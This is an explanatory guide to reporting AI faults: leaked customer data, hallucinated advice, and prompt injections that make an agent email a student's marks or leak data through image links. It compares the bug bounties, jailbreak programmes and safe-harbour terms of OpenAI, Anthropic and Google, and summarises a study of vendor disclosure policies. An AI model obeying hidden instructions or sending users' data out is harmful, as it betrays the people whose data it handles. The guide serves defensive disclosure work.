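A user who sees another customer's text reports it to the provider's security channel without trying to reproduce the leak. Testing the model may not reveal the cause, which can be in the ordinary software around it. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 because a flaw in a Redis client library, which connects software to a data store, let users see other people's chat data and payment-related information.

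The developer can safely compare the reply on the student's screen with the raw reply in the logs. If the stray paragraph is missing from the raw reply, the application added it, perhaps from another student's saved chat, and the developer has to fix that. If the paragraph was already in the input, it may have come from a badly edited handout.

If the suspect text appears in the raw reply but not in the input, it may be a real leak or the model may have invented it. A model that receives an empty or cut-off question can still produce fluent text, which may read like an answer to somebody else. Coherent writing and a real company's name are therefore weak evidence of a leak. Details that were never public would be much stronger evidence, but the finder should not investigate a stranger to check them. The provider should check them because it has the records.

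If the assistant sent out data because of a hidden instruction, the report goes to the developer, who gave the assistant an unrestricted email tool. The most useful evidence is a record of which software made the outgoing connection. If that software was the provider's own agent product, the report goes to the provider too. For instance, security company Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including indirect prompt injections and ways to take private information from a user's memories and chat history.

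PromptArmor, another security firm, demonstrated a less obvious leak, which the application blocked but OpenAI's log viewer did not. Images in a model's reply can leak data because the browser fetches each image from a web address, and an attacker can get the model to write private data into that address. The application removed such images before users saw them. But if a user marked the reply as bad and a developer opened it in the logs, the log viewer could load the image and send the data out, according to Red Hot Cyber. A report with this kind of evidence would go to the provider. The risk is also a good reason to read suspicious logs as plain text.

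If the model gives the false advice about the solvent without the application, the report should go to the provider's channel for model behaviour. OpenAI, for example, excludes hallucinations from its policy on CVE identifiers and directs people to report them through separate channels. If the advice appears only with a particular handout, the report should go to whoever maintains the handout. If it appears only with the instruction to be brief, the developer should rewrite the instruction. The raw reply is also worth checking, because the model may have written that the solvent is safe to heat only under a fume hood, and the application may have cut the sentence off after "heat".

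### What a usable report contains

A report should let a stranger repeat the test and understand why the result matters. The table gives an example for the hidden instruction, with invented figures.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected product | Chemistry assistant on the course website, with the model version, settings, time and request identifiers |
| Steps | Sign in as the test student; ask for a summary of the attached test page, which contains the hidden instruction |
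| Expected result | A summary and no email |
| Actual result | The assistant emailed the test student's invented name and marks to the tester's outside address |
| Rate | 12 of 100 attempts, each in a new conversation (95% interval: 7% to 20%) |
| Harm | Anyone who can edit a page that students ask about could collect their names and marks |
| Suggested remedy | Let the tool send email only to college addresses |
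| Not tested | Other models, other tools, and pages in other languages |

The expected result in a report needs a basis, such as the developer's instructions, the provider's rules or the department's safety sheet. Otherwise the recipient may reply that the model behaved as intended. Longpre and colleagues describe an exercise at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference, where the organisers gave participants documents setting out each model's purpose and scope. Participants prepared statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. A volunteer reporting a course chatbot will seldom have such a document, but can quote the rule the chatbot broke.

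The list of what was not tested stops the recipient from assuming too much. Without it, a developer might switch to another model and consider the problem solved, even though nobody has tried the attack on that model.

Reporters should also say whether the fault is already public or when they plan to publish it. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this to decide what is urgent, but only CERT/CC and Google ask for it on their forms.

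If the report also goes to the provider, the reporter should add the results of the direct test, since the provider may have no access to the course website. Better documentation can also increase the payment. Microsoft lists $30,000 for a high-quality report of a critical code-injection flaw in Copilot and $10,000 for a low-quality one.

### Common mistakes

People often ask a chatbot for its secret instructions and report whatever comes back, but the text may be a hallucination. In 2024 Microsoft listed such supposed leaks among the hallucinations that do not normally earn a bounty. The developer can find out by comparing the text with the real prompt. An outsider can ask again in several new conversations and see whether the wording stays the same, although a model may produce the same invented text repeatedly. If the prompt has been published, comparing the text with it is a better check.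 For example, *Just Ask* (2026) compared text extracted from xAI's chatbot Grok with the official version and found the two close in meaning.

Real leaks are common too. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (chatbots that people build inside ChatGPT) were vulnerable to system prompt extraction. But a real system prompt may contain only harmless instructions, such as a request to be brief. A report is much more likely to succeed if the prompt includes a password or another student's details and the reporter can explain how they confirmed that these are real.

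Models also generate fake program output and fake secrets. In 2024, OpenAI's bounty page on Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, excluded both. It also excluded code that really runs inside the sandbox, an isolated area OpenAI provides for running code. So a list of files in a chat reply does not prove that anyone has broken into a server.

Another mistake is to present a one-off output as though the model always behaves that way. A single dangerous reply may still be worth reporting, but the reporter should say that it happened once and give the number of failed attempts to reproduce it. Cropping earlier messages out of a screenshot is also misleading, because they may have led the model to the reply.

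Some people who report faults blame the model for permissions that the application gave it. For example, a student might send Anthropic a report titled "Claude emailed my marks to a stranger", but this will not get the college's email tool restricted.

Finally, people ask a language model to write the report and send it without checking. The report may be well organised but contain steps nobody has tried or a serious consequence nobody has observed, and someone then has to spend time finding this out. A model can help with the wording, especially for a reporter writing in a second language, but the reporter should carry out every step from a clean test account and delete any claim they cannot support. If a model also sorted the hundred test replies into passes and failures, the reporter should read the failures and a sample of the passes before giving a failure rate.

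## Which channel to use at each provider

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all pay for reports of security flaws through a bug bounty, and all three ask people to report problems with the model's output through a separate channel. They differ more on agent abuse, in which an attacker hijacks an agent or the agent does something harmful on its own. The last column gives the latest month in which the provider's page or a news report showed the terms, though the terms may be older. Providers change these terms often, so anyone reporting a fault should check the provider's site first.

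| Provider | Security flaws | Agent abuse | Model behaviour | Payment | Promised reply | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security Bug Bounty, on Bugcrowd | Safety Bug Bounty, on Bugcrowd | Model behaviour feedback form on OpenAI's website | Security: up to $100,000 before bonuses. Safety: up to $7,500. Form: nothing | Aims to acknowledge security reports within 3 business days | Security rules: November 2025. Reply time: June 2026. Safety bounty: July 2026. Security rewards: November 2026 |
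| Anthropic | Public bug bounty, on HackerOne | The same bounty if a permission control failed, otherwise usersafety@anthropic.com | usersafety@anthropic.com; separate bounties for some jailbreaks | Security: yes. Biological jailbreaks: up to $35,000. Email: no reward offered | Acknowledges security reports within 3 business days | Jailbreak bounty: March 2026. Bounty policy: June 2026. Email address: October 2026 |
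| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | The same programme | Feedback function inside the product | Up to $20,000 before bonuses | "Promptly", with no number of days | AI programme: October 2025. Reply pledge: November 2026 |

### OpenAI's two public bounties

Reports of flaws in OpenAI's own software and services, such as the titration reply that contained another customer's text, should go to the Security Bug Bounty. The program also covers less obvious parts of the company's systems. In *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, Rai describes how researchers from the startup Hacktron AI exploited a flaw in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum. The login tokens they obtained also worked for ChatGPT and GitHub. They got into one employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository, and proposed a change to the code to prove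 they had access. They did not explore sensitive information, and OpenAI fixed the flaws.

OpenAI raised its rewards for such reports in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), a critical flaw in ChatGPT, the programming agent Codex or the API can now earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* shows how bonuses raise the top reward to the advertised maximum. The $100,000 is multiplied by 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report, and a further bonus for a researcher in the top loyalty tier brings the total to $171,925. Without the loyalty bonus, the same report would earn $149,500. Before the increase, researchers at Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private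 chats.

OpenAI's bounty does not take reports that concern only the content of prompts and replies, unless the fault also has a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service the bounty covers. Code that runs outside the model's sandbox meets this condition. OpenAI asks finders to include the output of a command that identifies the machine, and it publishes sample output from inside the sandbox so they can check, before reporting, that their code did not just run there.

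The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI opened on 25 March 2026, takes problems that can cause real harm without being security vulnerabilities. OpenAI lists three categories:

- **Agentic risks.** An attacker's text hijacks a user's agent, an OpenAI agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale, or an agent takes some other action with "plausible and material harm". The requirement that an attack work at least half the time applies to the hijacking reports.
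- **Proprietary information.** The model's replies reveal confidential information related to its reasoning, or a flaw exposes other company secrets.
- **Account and platform integrity.** Someone gets round the controls against automated use, manipulates the signals OpenAI uses to decide which accounts to trust, or evades a suspension.

The last category shows the boundary with the security bounty most clearly. A way for a suspended user to get back in belongs in a safety report, while OpenAI wants a security report if users can reach features or data that their account has no permission to use. Choosing the wrong bounty should matter little, because the teams behind the two sort the submissions together and may move a report from one to the other.

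OpenAI's safety and security bounties pay different amounts. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* put the top safety reward at $7,500, for a severe, consistently reproducible problem reported with clear recommended fixes. The November increase applied to the security bounty, so a finder whose attack on an agent also breaks an access control should describe the access control failure first.

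Jailbreaks are outside the safety bounty too. OpenAI's examples are making a model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. The agents covered by the bounty include the Atlas browser, Codex, Operator and ChatGPT's connectors, according to SecurityWeek. These are all OpenAI's own products. The chemistry assistant that emailed a student's marks belongs to the college's developer, so it probably falls outside the programme even if it runs on an OpenAI model. The developer could still use the behaviour form to report that the model obeys hidden text.

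### OpenAI's routes for model behaviour

The false advice about the solvent goes on the model behaviour feedback form. OpenAI pays nothing for these reports and does not accept them through Bugcrowd. However, researchers can send papers on model safety, or on the disclosure of model weights or training data, to disclosure@openai.com, and OpenAI says it may reward them "in some very limited cases".

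OpenAI pays for one kind of jailbreak, through a programme that finders must apply to join. It began as a series of short campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first participant to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety, each from a clean chat, without triggering moderation. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several different prompts.

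OpenAI has since made the biological programme permanent and raised the top reward to $50,000, as NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reported when testing began on GPT-5.6. Applicants must meet OpenAI's criteria and sign a non-disclosure agreement to get access. Someone who finds a biological jailbreak by chance therefore can't collect the reward just by submitting it, but can apply to the programme or report the jailbreak through the ordinary form without payment.

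OpenAI also has a framework for how it tracks and discloses cases in which its models act against its intentions, but the framework does not replace any of these channels.

### Why many OpenAI faults have no CVE identifier

OpenAI can assign CVE identifiers. Under its November 2025 policy, it generally assigns them to security flaws in software it distributes, such as programs people install on their own computers, if the flaws are exploitable and important. Misconfigurations don't qualify. OpenAI generally doesn't assign identifiers to "server-side issues", which are flaws in the software on its own machines, and it excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour altogether.

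If students in the chemistry course had installed a programming tool with a flaw that let a stranger read their files, the flaw would probably get a number in the public catalogue. The leak of another customer's text probably would not, though it might have exposed far more people. The solvent answer could not get one. Most of what can go wrong in a hosted model is therefore missing from the catalogue.

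The policy makes some sense, since customers have no fix to install when the flaw is on OpenAI's servers. But the identifiers also form a historical record. A college choosing between two providers might want to know how often each has mixed up its customers' data, and it can't learn that from a catalogue that omits such cases. A provider that distributes a lot of software could even look worse than one that keeps everything on its own servers.

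OpenAI's policy is also hard to reconcile with the CVE Program's rules, which do not let an organisation refuse an identifier solely because the product runs in the cloud. The word "generally" in the policy allows OpenAI to make exceptions. Someone who finds a serious server-side flaw can ask for one, preferably explaining what customers would need to do about the flaw, such as replacing their access keys or checking their logs.

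A finder who wants a public record can also write one. OpenAI asks reporters to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and says it will then agree on a disclosure timetable with them. If it publishes an advisory, it will credit the reporter by name or alias on request. OpenAI lists its public CVE identifiers on its Trust Portal, but because of these exclusions, an empty search there is weak evidence that a service has had no problems.

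### Anthropic's bug bounty

Anthropic has closed its older HackerOne disclosure programme to new reports and now directs people to its public bug bounty on the same site. The bounty, whose policy dates from May 2026, covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Testers must register their accounts with the email alias that HackerOne gives them and put their HackerOne name in a header on every request. Someone who notices a leak during ordinary use will have done neither, but can still use the submission form linked from Anthropic's disclosure policy.

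Several of Anthropic's rules affect what a finder gets paid. Anthropic rewards only the first reproducible report of a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. For the first month after a feature's preview or beta release, it treats flaws in that feature as outside its core products. It may pay $100 for a flaw that another company has to fix if Anthropic coordinates the repair. It requires a working demonstration of every flaw, and may close reports from an AI or automated scanner that are false or purely theoretical. Whoever submits a report must also declare that they are the rightful author of the work, so people who used a model to find or write up a flaw should check that they can truthfully make that declaration.

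Anthropic has no separate bounty for agent abuse, as OpenAI does. If Claude Code runs a command without asking for required permission, the report goes to the HackerOne programme. The right channel is less clear when Claude acts on a hidden instruction using a tool the user had allowed, because no permission control has failed and Anthropic excludes "issues related to model content and responses" from the bounty. If private data left the user's account, the finder could reasonably try HackerOne, since that is a security consequence. Other cases of this kind could go to the safety address.

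### Which Anthropic address is current

Anthropic has published two addresses for reporting safety issues and jailbreaks. Its disclosure policy of February 2025 lists usersafety@anthropic.com, and its HackerOne policy of May 2026 lists modelbugbounty@anthropic.com for the same kinds of report. The second address may not have replaced the first, because Anthropic's Transparency Hub listed usersafety@anthropic.com when it was updated on 23 July 2026 and still did in October.

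The best choice is therefore usersafety@anthropic.com for users of Anthropic services who want to report a safety issue, a jailbreak or a similar concern. The other address appears in the rules for bounty hunters and may well still work. Someone who came through HackerOne can write to both. Either way, Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem.

A researcher who is unsure whether Anthropic's rules allow a planned test can email questions about the bounty to bugbounty@anthropic.com and questions about the general disclosure policy to disclosure@anthropic.com. Asking before the test is worthwhile because the answer may determine whether the safe harbour applies.

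### Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks

Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks in a separate programme on HackerOne. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets forbidden answers to a wide range of requests. The programme tests Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and blocking dangerous material in the model's inputs and outputs. Participants try to get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic gives them.

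Accepted applicants get free access to a copy of the latest model and its classifiers, for authorised testing only, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can tell people that the programme exists and that they take part, but they can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. These terms may be fair for a paid specialist. An academic who intends to publish should consider them before joining, because emailing a report doesn't require signing anything.

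Another HackerOne programme accepts reports of jailbreaks that unlock Claude Fable 5's ability to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has proposed rating these from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to tools an attacker already has, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other factors. For example, getting the model to find a well-known flaw that every scanner already detects would be rated CJS-0.

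Anthropic does not try to prevent people from extracting Claude's system prompts, since it publishes them. A student who gets Claude to recite its instructions therefore has nothing to report to this programme. Anthropic takes reports of jailbreaks through HackerOne and comments on the scale and the safeguards at cyber-safeguards@anthropic.com.

### Google's AI programme

Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, after two years of accepting AI reports under a broader programme for abuse. It sorts the attacks it pays for by what they do to the victim. As SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes them, these include attacks that:

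- change a victim's account or data
- leak sensitive information without the user's approval
- copy a model's parameters
- persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment
- use server-side features without authorisation
- persistently stop a service from working
- plant code on Google-branded pages that makes phishing convincing.

The reward also depends on the product. Google's flagship tier includes AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes AI Studio, where developers try out Gemini, and Jules, a programming agent. An attack that changes a victim's account or data can earn up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. An attack that leaks sensitive data can earn up to $15,000 in either tier and $10,000 in Google's other AI products. The maximum for phishing or stealing a model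 is $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that bonuses can bring the highest award to $30,000.

Google says that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are outside the programme, but it does pay for attacks that make an assistant leak data without its user's approval, and indirect prompt injection is an obvious way to do that. Google seems to pay for the harm rather than the method. A report titled "Prompt injection in Gemini" is likely to be refused quickly, so it is better to describe the harm the same attack causes, as in "A shared document makes Gemini send the owner's files to a stranger". The finder must have verified the claim and should describe the threat in plain language, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty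 with $30,000 Top Reward*.

Finders who report to Google's AI programme don't have to decide whether they have a security flaw or an abuse risk, because one panel considers both and gives the higher of the possible rewards. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google has advised people to choose its general Google and Alphabet Vulnerability Reward Program if they are unsure which of its many programmes to use.

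Google's open-source bug bounty may be closed to reports of product vulnerabilities. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported in October that Google had stopped accepting them after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers. The freeze affects anyone who finds a flaw in code that Google publishes for others to use, but it does not close Google's AI programme.

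Google asks people to report bad content with the reporting function inside the product, and to include the model, the context and other details. This works for someone using the Gemini app but less well for the chemistry student, whose course website has no Google reporting button. If the chatbot runs on Gemini, its developer could try to reproduce the solvent answer in AI Studio and report it from there.

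### When Google publishes a report

Google will start to automatically publish some of the reports it pays for. Google's *Expanding Transparency* sets four conditions. The finder must have submitted the report on or after 1 December 2026 and received a reward of at least $10,000. At least 30 days must have passed since the repair, and at least 7 since Google paid the reward and told the finder. The report must not come from a special event or grant, since these may involve unreleased products.

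Suppose Google repairs a flaw on 10 January 2027 and issues a $15,000 reward on 5 February. Google could publish once 30 days have passed since the repair (9 February) and 7 days since the reward (12 February), so from 12 February. Before then, the finder can choose to be anonymous and propose edits, such as removing a session cookie or the name of a test account. Anyone whose report includes a student's details should ask for them to be removed at this stage, though it is much better to leave them out of the report.

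Google describes this as a rule for the Google and Alphabet programme and does not mention the AI programme by name, so finders should check the AI programme's own rules before assuming it applies. If it does, reports in the lower categories, such as phishing or copied models, would normally earn too little to meet the $10,000 threshold for publication. Reports about leaked data could still be published.

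Even so, this goes further than OpenAI's policy on CVE identifiers, because Google would publish the report itself, and a flaw on Google's own servers would qualify.

### Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek

Microsoft pays for reports of flaws in its Copilot assistants through the Copilot Bounty Program. The reward depends partly on severity, so finders should read Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems before reporting and state which kind of flaw they think they have found. A chatbot that a college builds on Microsoft's Azure platform is not a Copilot product, so its developer should look for the Microsoft programme that lists the Azure service by name.

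For Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, the quickest place to start is the product's security.txt file, which links to the disclosure policy. If the policy's list of exclusions includes model output, a report about a false or harmful answer belongs with the product's feedback function or support team. A finder who sends it to the security address may wait weeks only to be told to use one of those channels.

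Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have released models that other people can download and run, so the finder first has to work out whether a fault comes from the model or from the company running it. A chatbot that advertises a DeepSeek model may have no connection to DeepSeek's servers. If one customer sees another's text, the finder should report it to the company that runs the servers. If the model gives the same dangerous advice wherever it is run, the report should go to the company that trained it, although a corrected version will not replace the copies people already have.

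### Models bought through a cloud platform

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Its disclosure policy excludes systems run by third parties, even those on an Anthropic web address, and Anthropic tells people who find faults in them to follow the third party's rules. Anthropic is therefore likely to reject a report sent to its HackerOne programme about a leak from Amazon's Bedrock service. That report should go through AWS's security channel.

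Reports of bad advice from a chatbot that uses Claude through Bedrock should go to usersafety@anthropic.com and include the platform's name, the model version, the time and the platform's request identifier.

### Safe harbour for research on model behaviour

Under its security bounty rules, OpenAI does not pay for reports of model issues such as jailbreaks, but it extends its safe harbour to research on them that follows the policy. To qualify, researchers must use their own accounts, leave other people's data alone, report the issue without threats or demands, and keep the details confidential until OpenAI allows publication. Someone who posts a jailbreak online an hour after finding it may well lose this protection.

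Anthropic's position is less clear. It welcomes emails about jailbreaks, but its disclosure policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", and its safe harbour protects research that follows the policy. Someone who tests jailbreaks from an ordinary account is therefore invited to report them but has no clear promise that Anthropic won't take action. Participants in the jailbreak bounties have permission to test within the programme's limits. HackerOne has a separate safe harbour setting for AI research, which is blank in the record of Anthropic's May policy. That may only mean that nobody changed the setting in that version, so it would be worth asking Anthropic.

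Anthropic also requires that researchers not live in a country under United States sanctions, which rules out some students. A vulnerability disclosed before a policy changes is still governed by the earlier version, so researchers should save a copy of the policy on the day they report.

Researchers testing Google's products should read the programme's legal terms before they start, because the button for reporting content doesn't show how much deliberate testing Google permits. A provider that promises not to sue may still close a researcher's account, and a teacher who tests jailbreaks from the account that runs a course could lose access for the whole class. Using a separate test account reduces that risk, if the provider's rules allow one.

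### Confidentiality and reply times

Google asks finders to give reasonable notice before they publish a security flaw. OpenAI requires them to get permission first, which it aims to give within 90 days of receiving the report (by 30 May for a report received on 1 March). Anthropic requires written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it.

Anthropic is stricter with other organisations than with itself. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reported that in 2027 Anthropic will shorten the disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws it reports to other organisations, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. The same reasoning applies to flaws in Anthropic's own products. A finder could reasonably cite the 30 days when proposing a disclosure date to Anthropic, though the policy does not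 oblige Anthropic to accept it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but neither they nor Google set a deadline for repairs. OpenAI promises to act "in a timely manner", Google "in a sensible timeframe" and Anthropic "promptly", to the extent feasible. Google also says it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, which must slow down its reviewers.

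Providers make even weaker commitments about reports of model behaviour than about vulnerability reports. Anthropic gives no reply time for usersafety@anthropic.com, and OpenAI's three-day reply time applies to vulnerability reports, not to its behaviour form. People who use these routes should keep a copy of what they send and not expect to hear the outcome.

### Routes for ordinary users

The feedback button next to a bad reply is usually the quickest way to report it, and most people do not need a bounty programme. The button may send the conversation along with the complaint, so users should check the chat for private details first. In a course chatbot, any feedback button belongs to the developer. A student who uses it to report the solvent answer is telling the college or the tutoring company, and the report may not reach the model's provider.

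The support team is a better choice when the user needs an answer, such as when someone else has got into their account. Support staff can also pass on a security report from someone who can't find the right form. The sender should say in the first line that the message concerns a security problem, since support teams mostly deal with passwords and bills. Claude's help centre has separate articles for the two main cases, one on reporting and removing content and one where Anthropic refers people with a security vulnerability to its disclosure policy.

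A privacy request asks an organisation to show, correct or delete the personal data it holds about someone. People in the European Union and the United Kingdom have a legal right to make one, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. A student who wants the chemistry chatbot's records of her marks deleted should usually start with the college, because it decided to collect them. If ChatGPT or Claude itself makes false claims about her in answer to a stranger's question, she should write to the provider. A leak that is still going on needs to go to the security channel the same day, because a month is too long to wait.

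Sexual imagery of children needs a different route. People can report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, in the United States, or to the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom. Reports should include the material's location. If a chatbot has had a sexual conversation with a pupil or encouraged one to self-harm, the school's safeguarding lead needs to know first, because the pupil may need help long before the provider reads a report. If a child is in immediate danger, the police are the right channel.

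## Why providers handle model behaviour apart from security bugs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most model behaviour out of their security bounties, which is not unusual. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh examined the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors and found that those mentioning jailbreaks or false answers usually exclude them. The vendors' reasons make sense for a chatbot that only writes text, but several become much weaker once the model can send email or open files. Most are also better reasons for not paying for a report than for not accepting it.

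### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues took vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, in nine AI categories such as model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. They looked for each company's reporting policy in security.txt files, on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and on the company's website. They found a policy or at least a contact address for 168 companies, and 48 of these mentioned AI faults. They divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages to check the labels. Their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

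Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reports. About 40% paid for reports, 16% had a full policy but did not pay, and 8% gave only a contact. Only 18% of the 264 mentioned AI risks. Among model providers, 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms.

The study sorts the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors (17%) explain how to report at least some AI faults. OpenAI was among them, although at the time it sent reports of model behaviour to an unpaid channel outside its bounty. The 115 "silent" vendors (44%) accept reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI, though they may still act on an AI fault. Cursor's policy did not mention AI faults, for example, but the company had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Only seven of the 103 "restrictive" vendors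 (39%) explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind.

Policies that do mention AI faults accept some kinds far more often than others. The table shows how often Piao and colleagues found each kind in scope or out of scope.

| Kind of fault | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model through its replies | 9 | 1 | 90% |
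| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The study's summary gives acceptance rates of 45% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, while its main text gives 42% and 14%. The difference hardly matters because the counts are so small. If one of the six exclusions of hallucination became an acceptance, the rate would double from 14% to 29%. The overall pattern is more reliable. When vendors describe a fault by the security goal it breaks, such as keeping one customer's data away from another, they accept it in 29 of 32 mentions.

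The study's data end in August 2025, before Google launched its AI programme and OpenAI launched its safety bounty. OpenAI now pays for some reports of hijacked agents, so it no longer fits the study's description of a company that offers only a separate, unpaid channel for reporting AI faults.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with real incidents. They began with 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, and kept the 320 that involved 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such content problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention to model theft and to inputs crafted to fool a model, which together accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

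The comparison shows that many of the failures the public knows about are of a kind that few vendors ask anyone to report. The study recommends that vendors at least track these failures through a dedicated channel, but doesn't ask them to make the failures eligible for bounties. The comparison doesn't prove that vendors have the wrong priorities, because journalists notice a chatbot that insults people but may never hear of a security flaw that a company fixed quietly.

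### Impact and expected behaviour

Vendors most often excluded AI faults because the reports did not show enough impact, a reason eight of them gave. Impact is hard to show for text because the harm depends on what the reader does with it. The false advice about the solvent may injure a student who then heats a flask on an open bench, but not one who asked only out of curiosity. Amazon says in its policy that such problems may concern responsible use of AI, with "no clear application security impact" for it to verify. That is a fair reason for a security team to hand the report to somebody else, but it doesn't make the advice less dangerous. Impact is much easier to show if the model has an email tool, because the tester can present the email that the model sent.

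Seven vendors said the model was behaving as expected, which is hard to dispute unless the vendor has published what it expects. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes how a reporter may collect alarming examples that are only the occasional mistakes to be expected from a statistical system. It also describes how a vendor may dismiss a valid report by saying that the system is within its normal error rate, which nobody outside can check.

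Their example is a spam filter. A user who reports one missed email tells the filter's maker very little, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to some extra training data. A report that describes an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more useful. By the same reasoning, a finding that the model leaves out safety warnings whenever someone asks it to be brief is a stronger report than one false sentence about a solvent, because it describes a method and predicts further failures.

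Cattell and colleagues describe a range of errors, from those serious enough to report after a single occurrence to those that matter only in huge numbers. They say someone has to judge each case, which is slow, and the judge is normally the company whose product failed.

### The user's own session

Google gave another reason in 2024, when it explained why its bounty excluded jailbreaks. It said they "typically impact a user's own session", which makes their harm to users hard to assess. For example, a student who gets the chemistry tutor to swear affects only their own session.

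This argument is less convincing when the answer could help the user hurt people outside the session. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and design explosives.

The reason hardly applies to an agent that reads outside material, because the user is often the victim. A session with access to a shared calendar or a class mailing list can also affect people who have never used the assistant.

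### Failures that do not repeat

Five vendors in the Edinburgh study excluded faults because they could not reproduce them. Meta's policy, for example, refers to problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Cattell and colleagues add that users usually can't see which version of a hosted model they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the provider has fixed it.

These are good reasons to ask for a version, a date and a count of attempts, but they don't justify excluding every fault that appears only some of the time. OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to succeed at least half the time, which shows that a provider can set a numerical standard, even if half is a high one.

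Tools don't make a model more consistent, but they can make its inconsistency less of a protection against attacks. Suppose a hidden instruction works in only 2% of attempts, and an attacker emails it to 100 members of staff whose assistants read their mail. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A reviewer who tries the same attack ten times will probably not see it succeed.

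### Answers available elsewhere

Google's first rules for AI bounties (Google, 2023) excluded harmful uses of a model that were already possible with other tools, including asking harmful questions whose answers were already online. Google's abuse rules contain the same exclusion, and OpenAI's safety bounty has a similar one.

Such a rule keeps out many trivial reports. If the first page of search results explains how to pick a simple lock, a model that explains it too adds almost nothing. But "available" information ranges from a popular encyclopaedia to fragments scattered across forty technical papers. A model that finds the fragments, puts them in order and corrects the reader's mistakes provides something the papers do not. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks handles this better than a yes-or-no rule because it rates how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker already has.

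The exclusion doesn't apply to actions a model takes through tools, such as emailing a student's marks to a stranger, because a search engine can't take those actions. It also gives no reason to dismiss false statements, since a dangerous claim about a solvent is just as dangerous when an unreliable website makes it too.

### Fixes and the number of jailbreaks

OpenAI says on its security bounty page that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. This is probably the best-known reason, but the Edinburgh study found only two vendors that gave it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, agrees that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely than those in ordinary software, but adds that they can still be easy to exploit.

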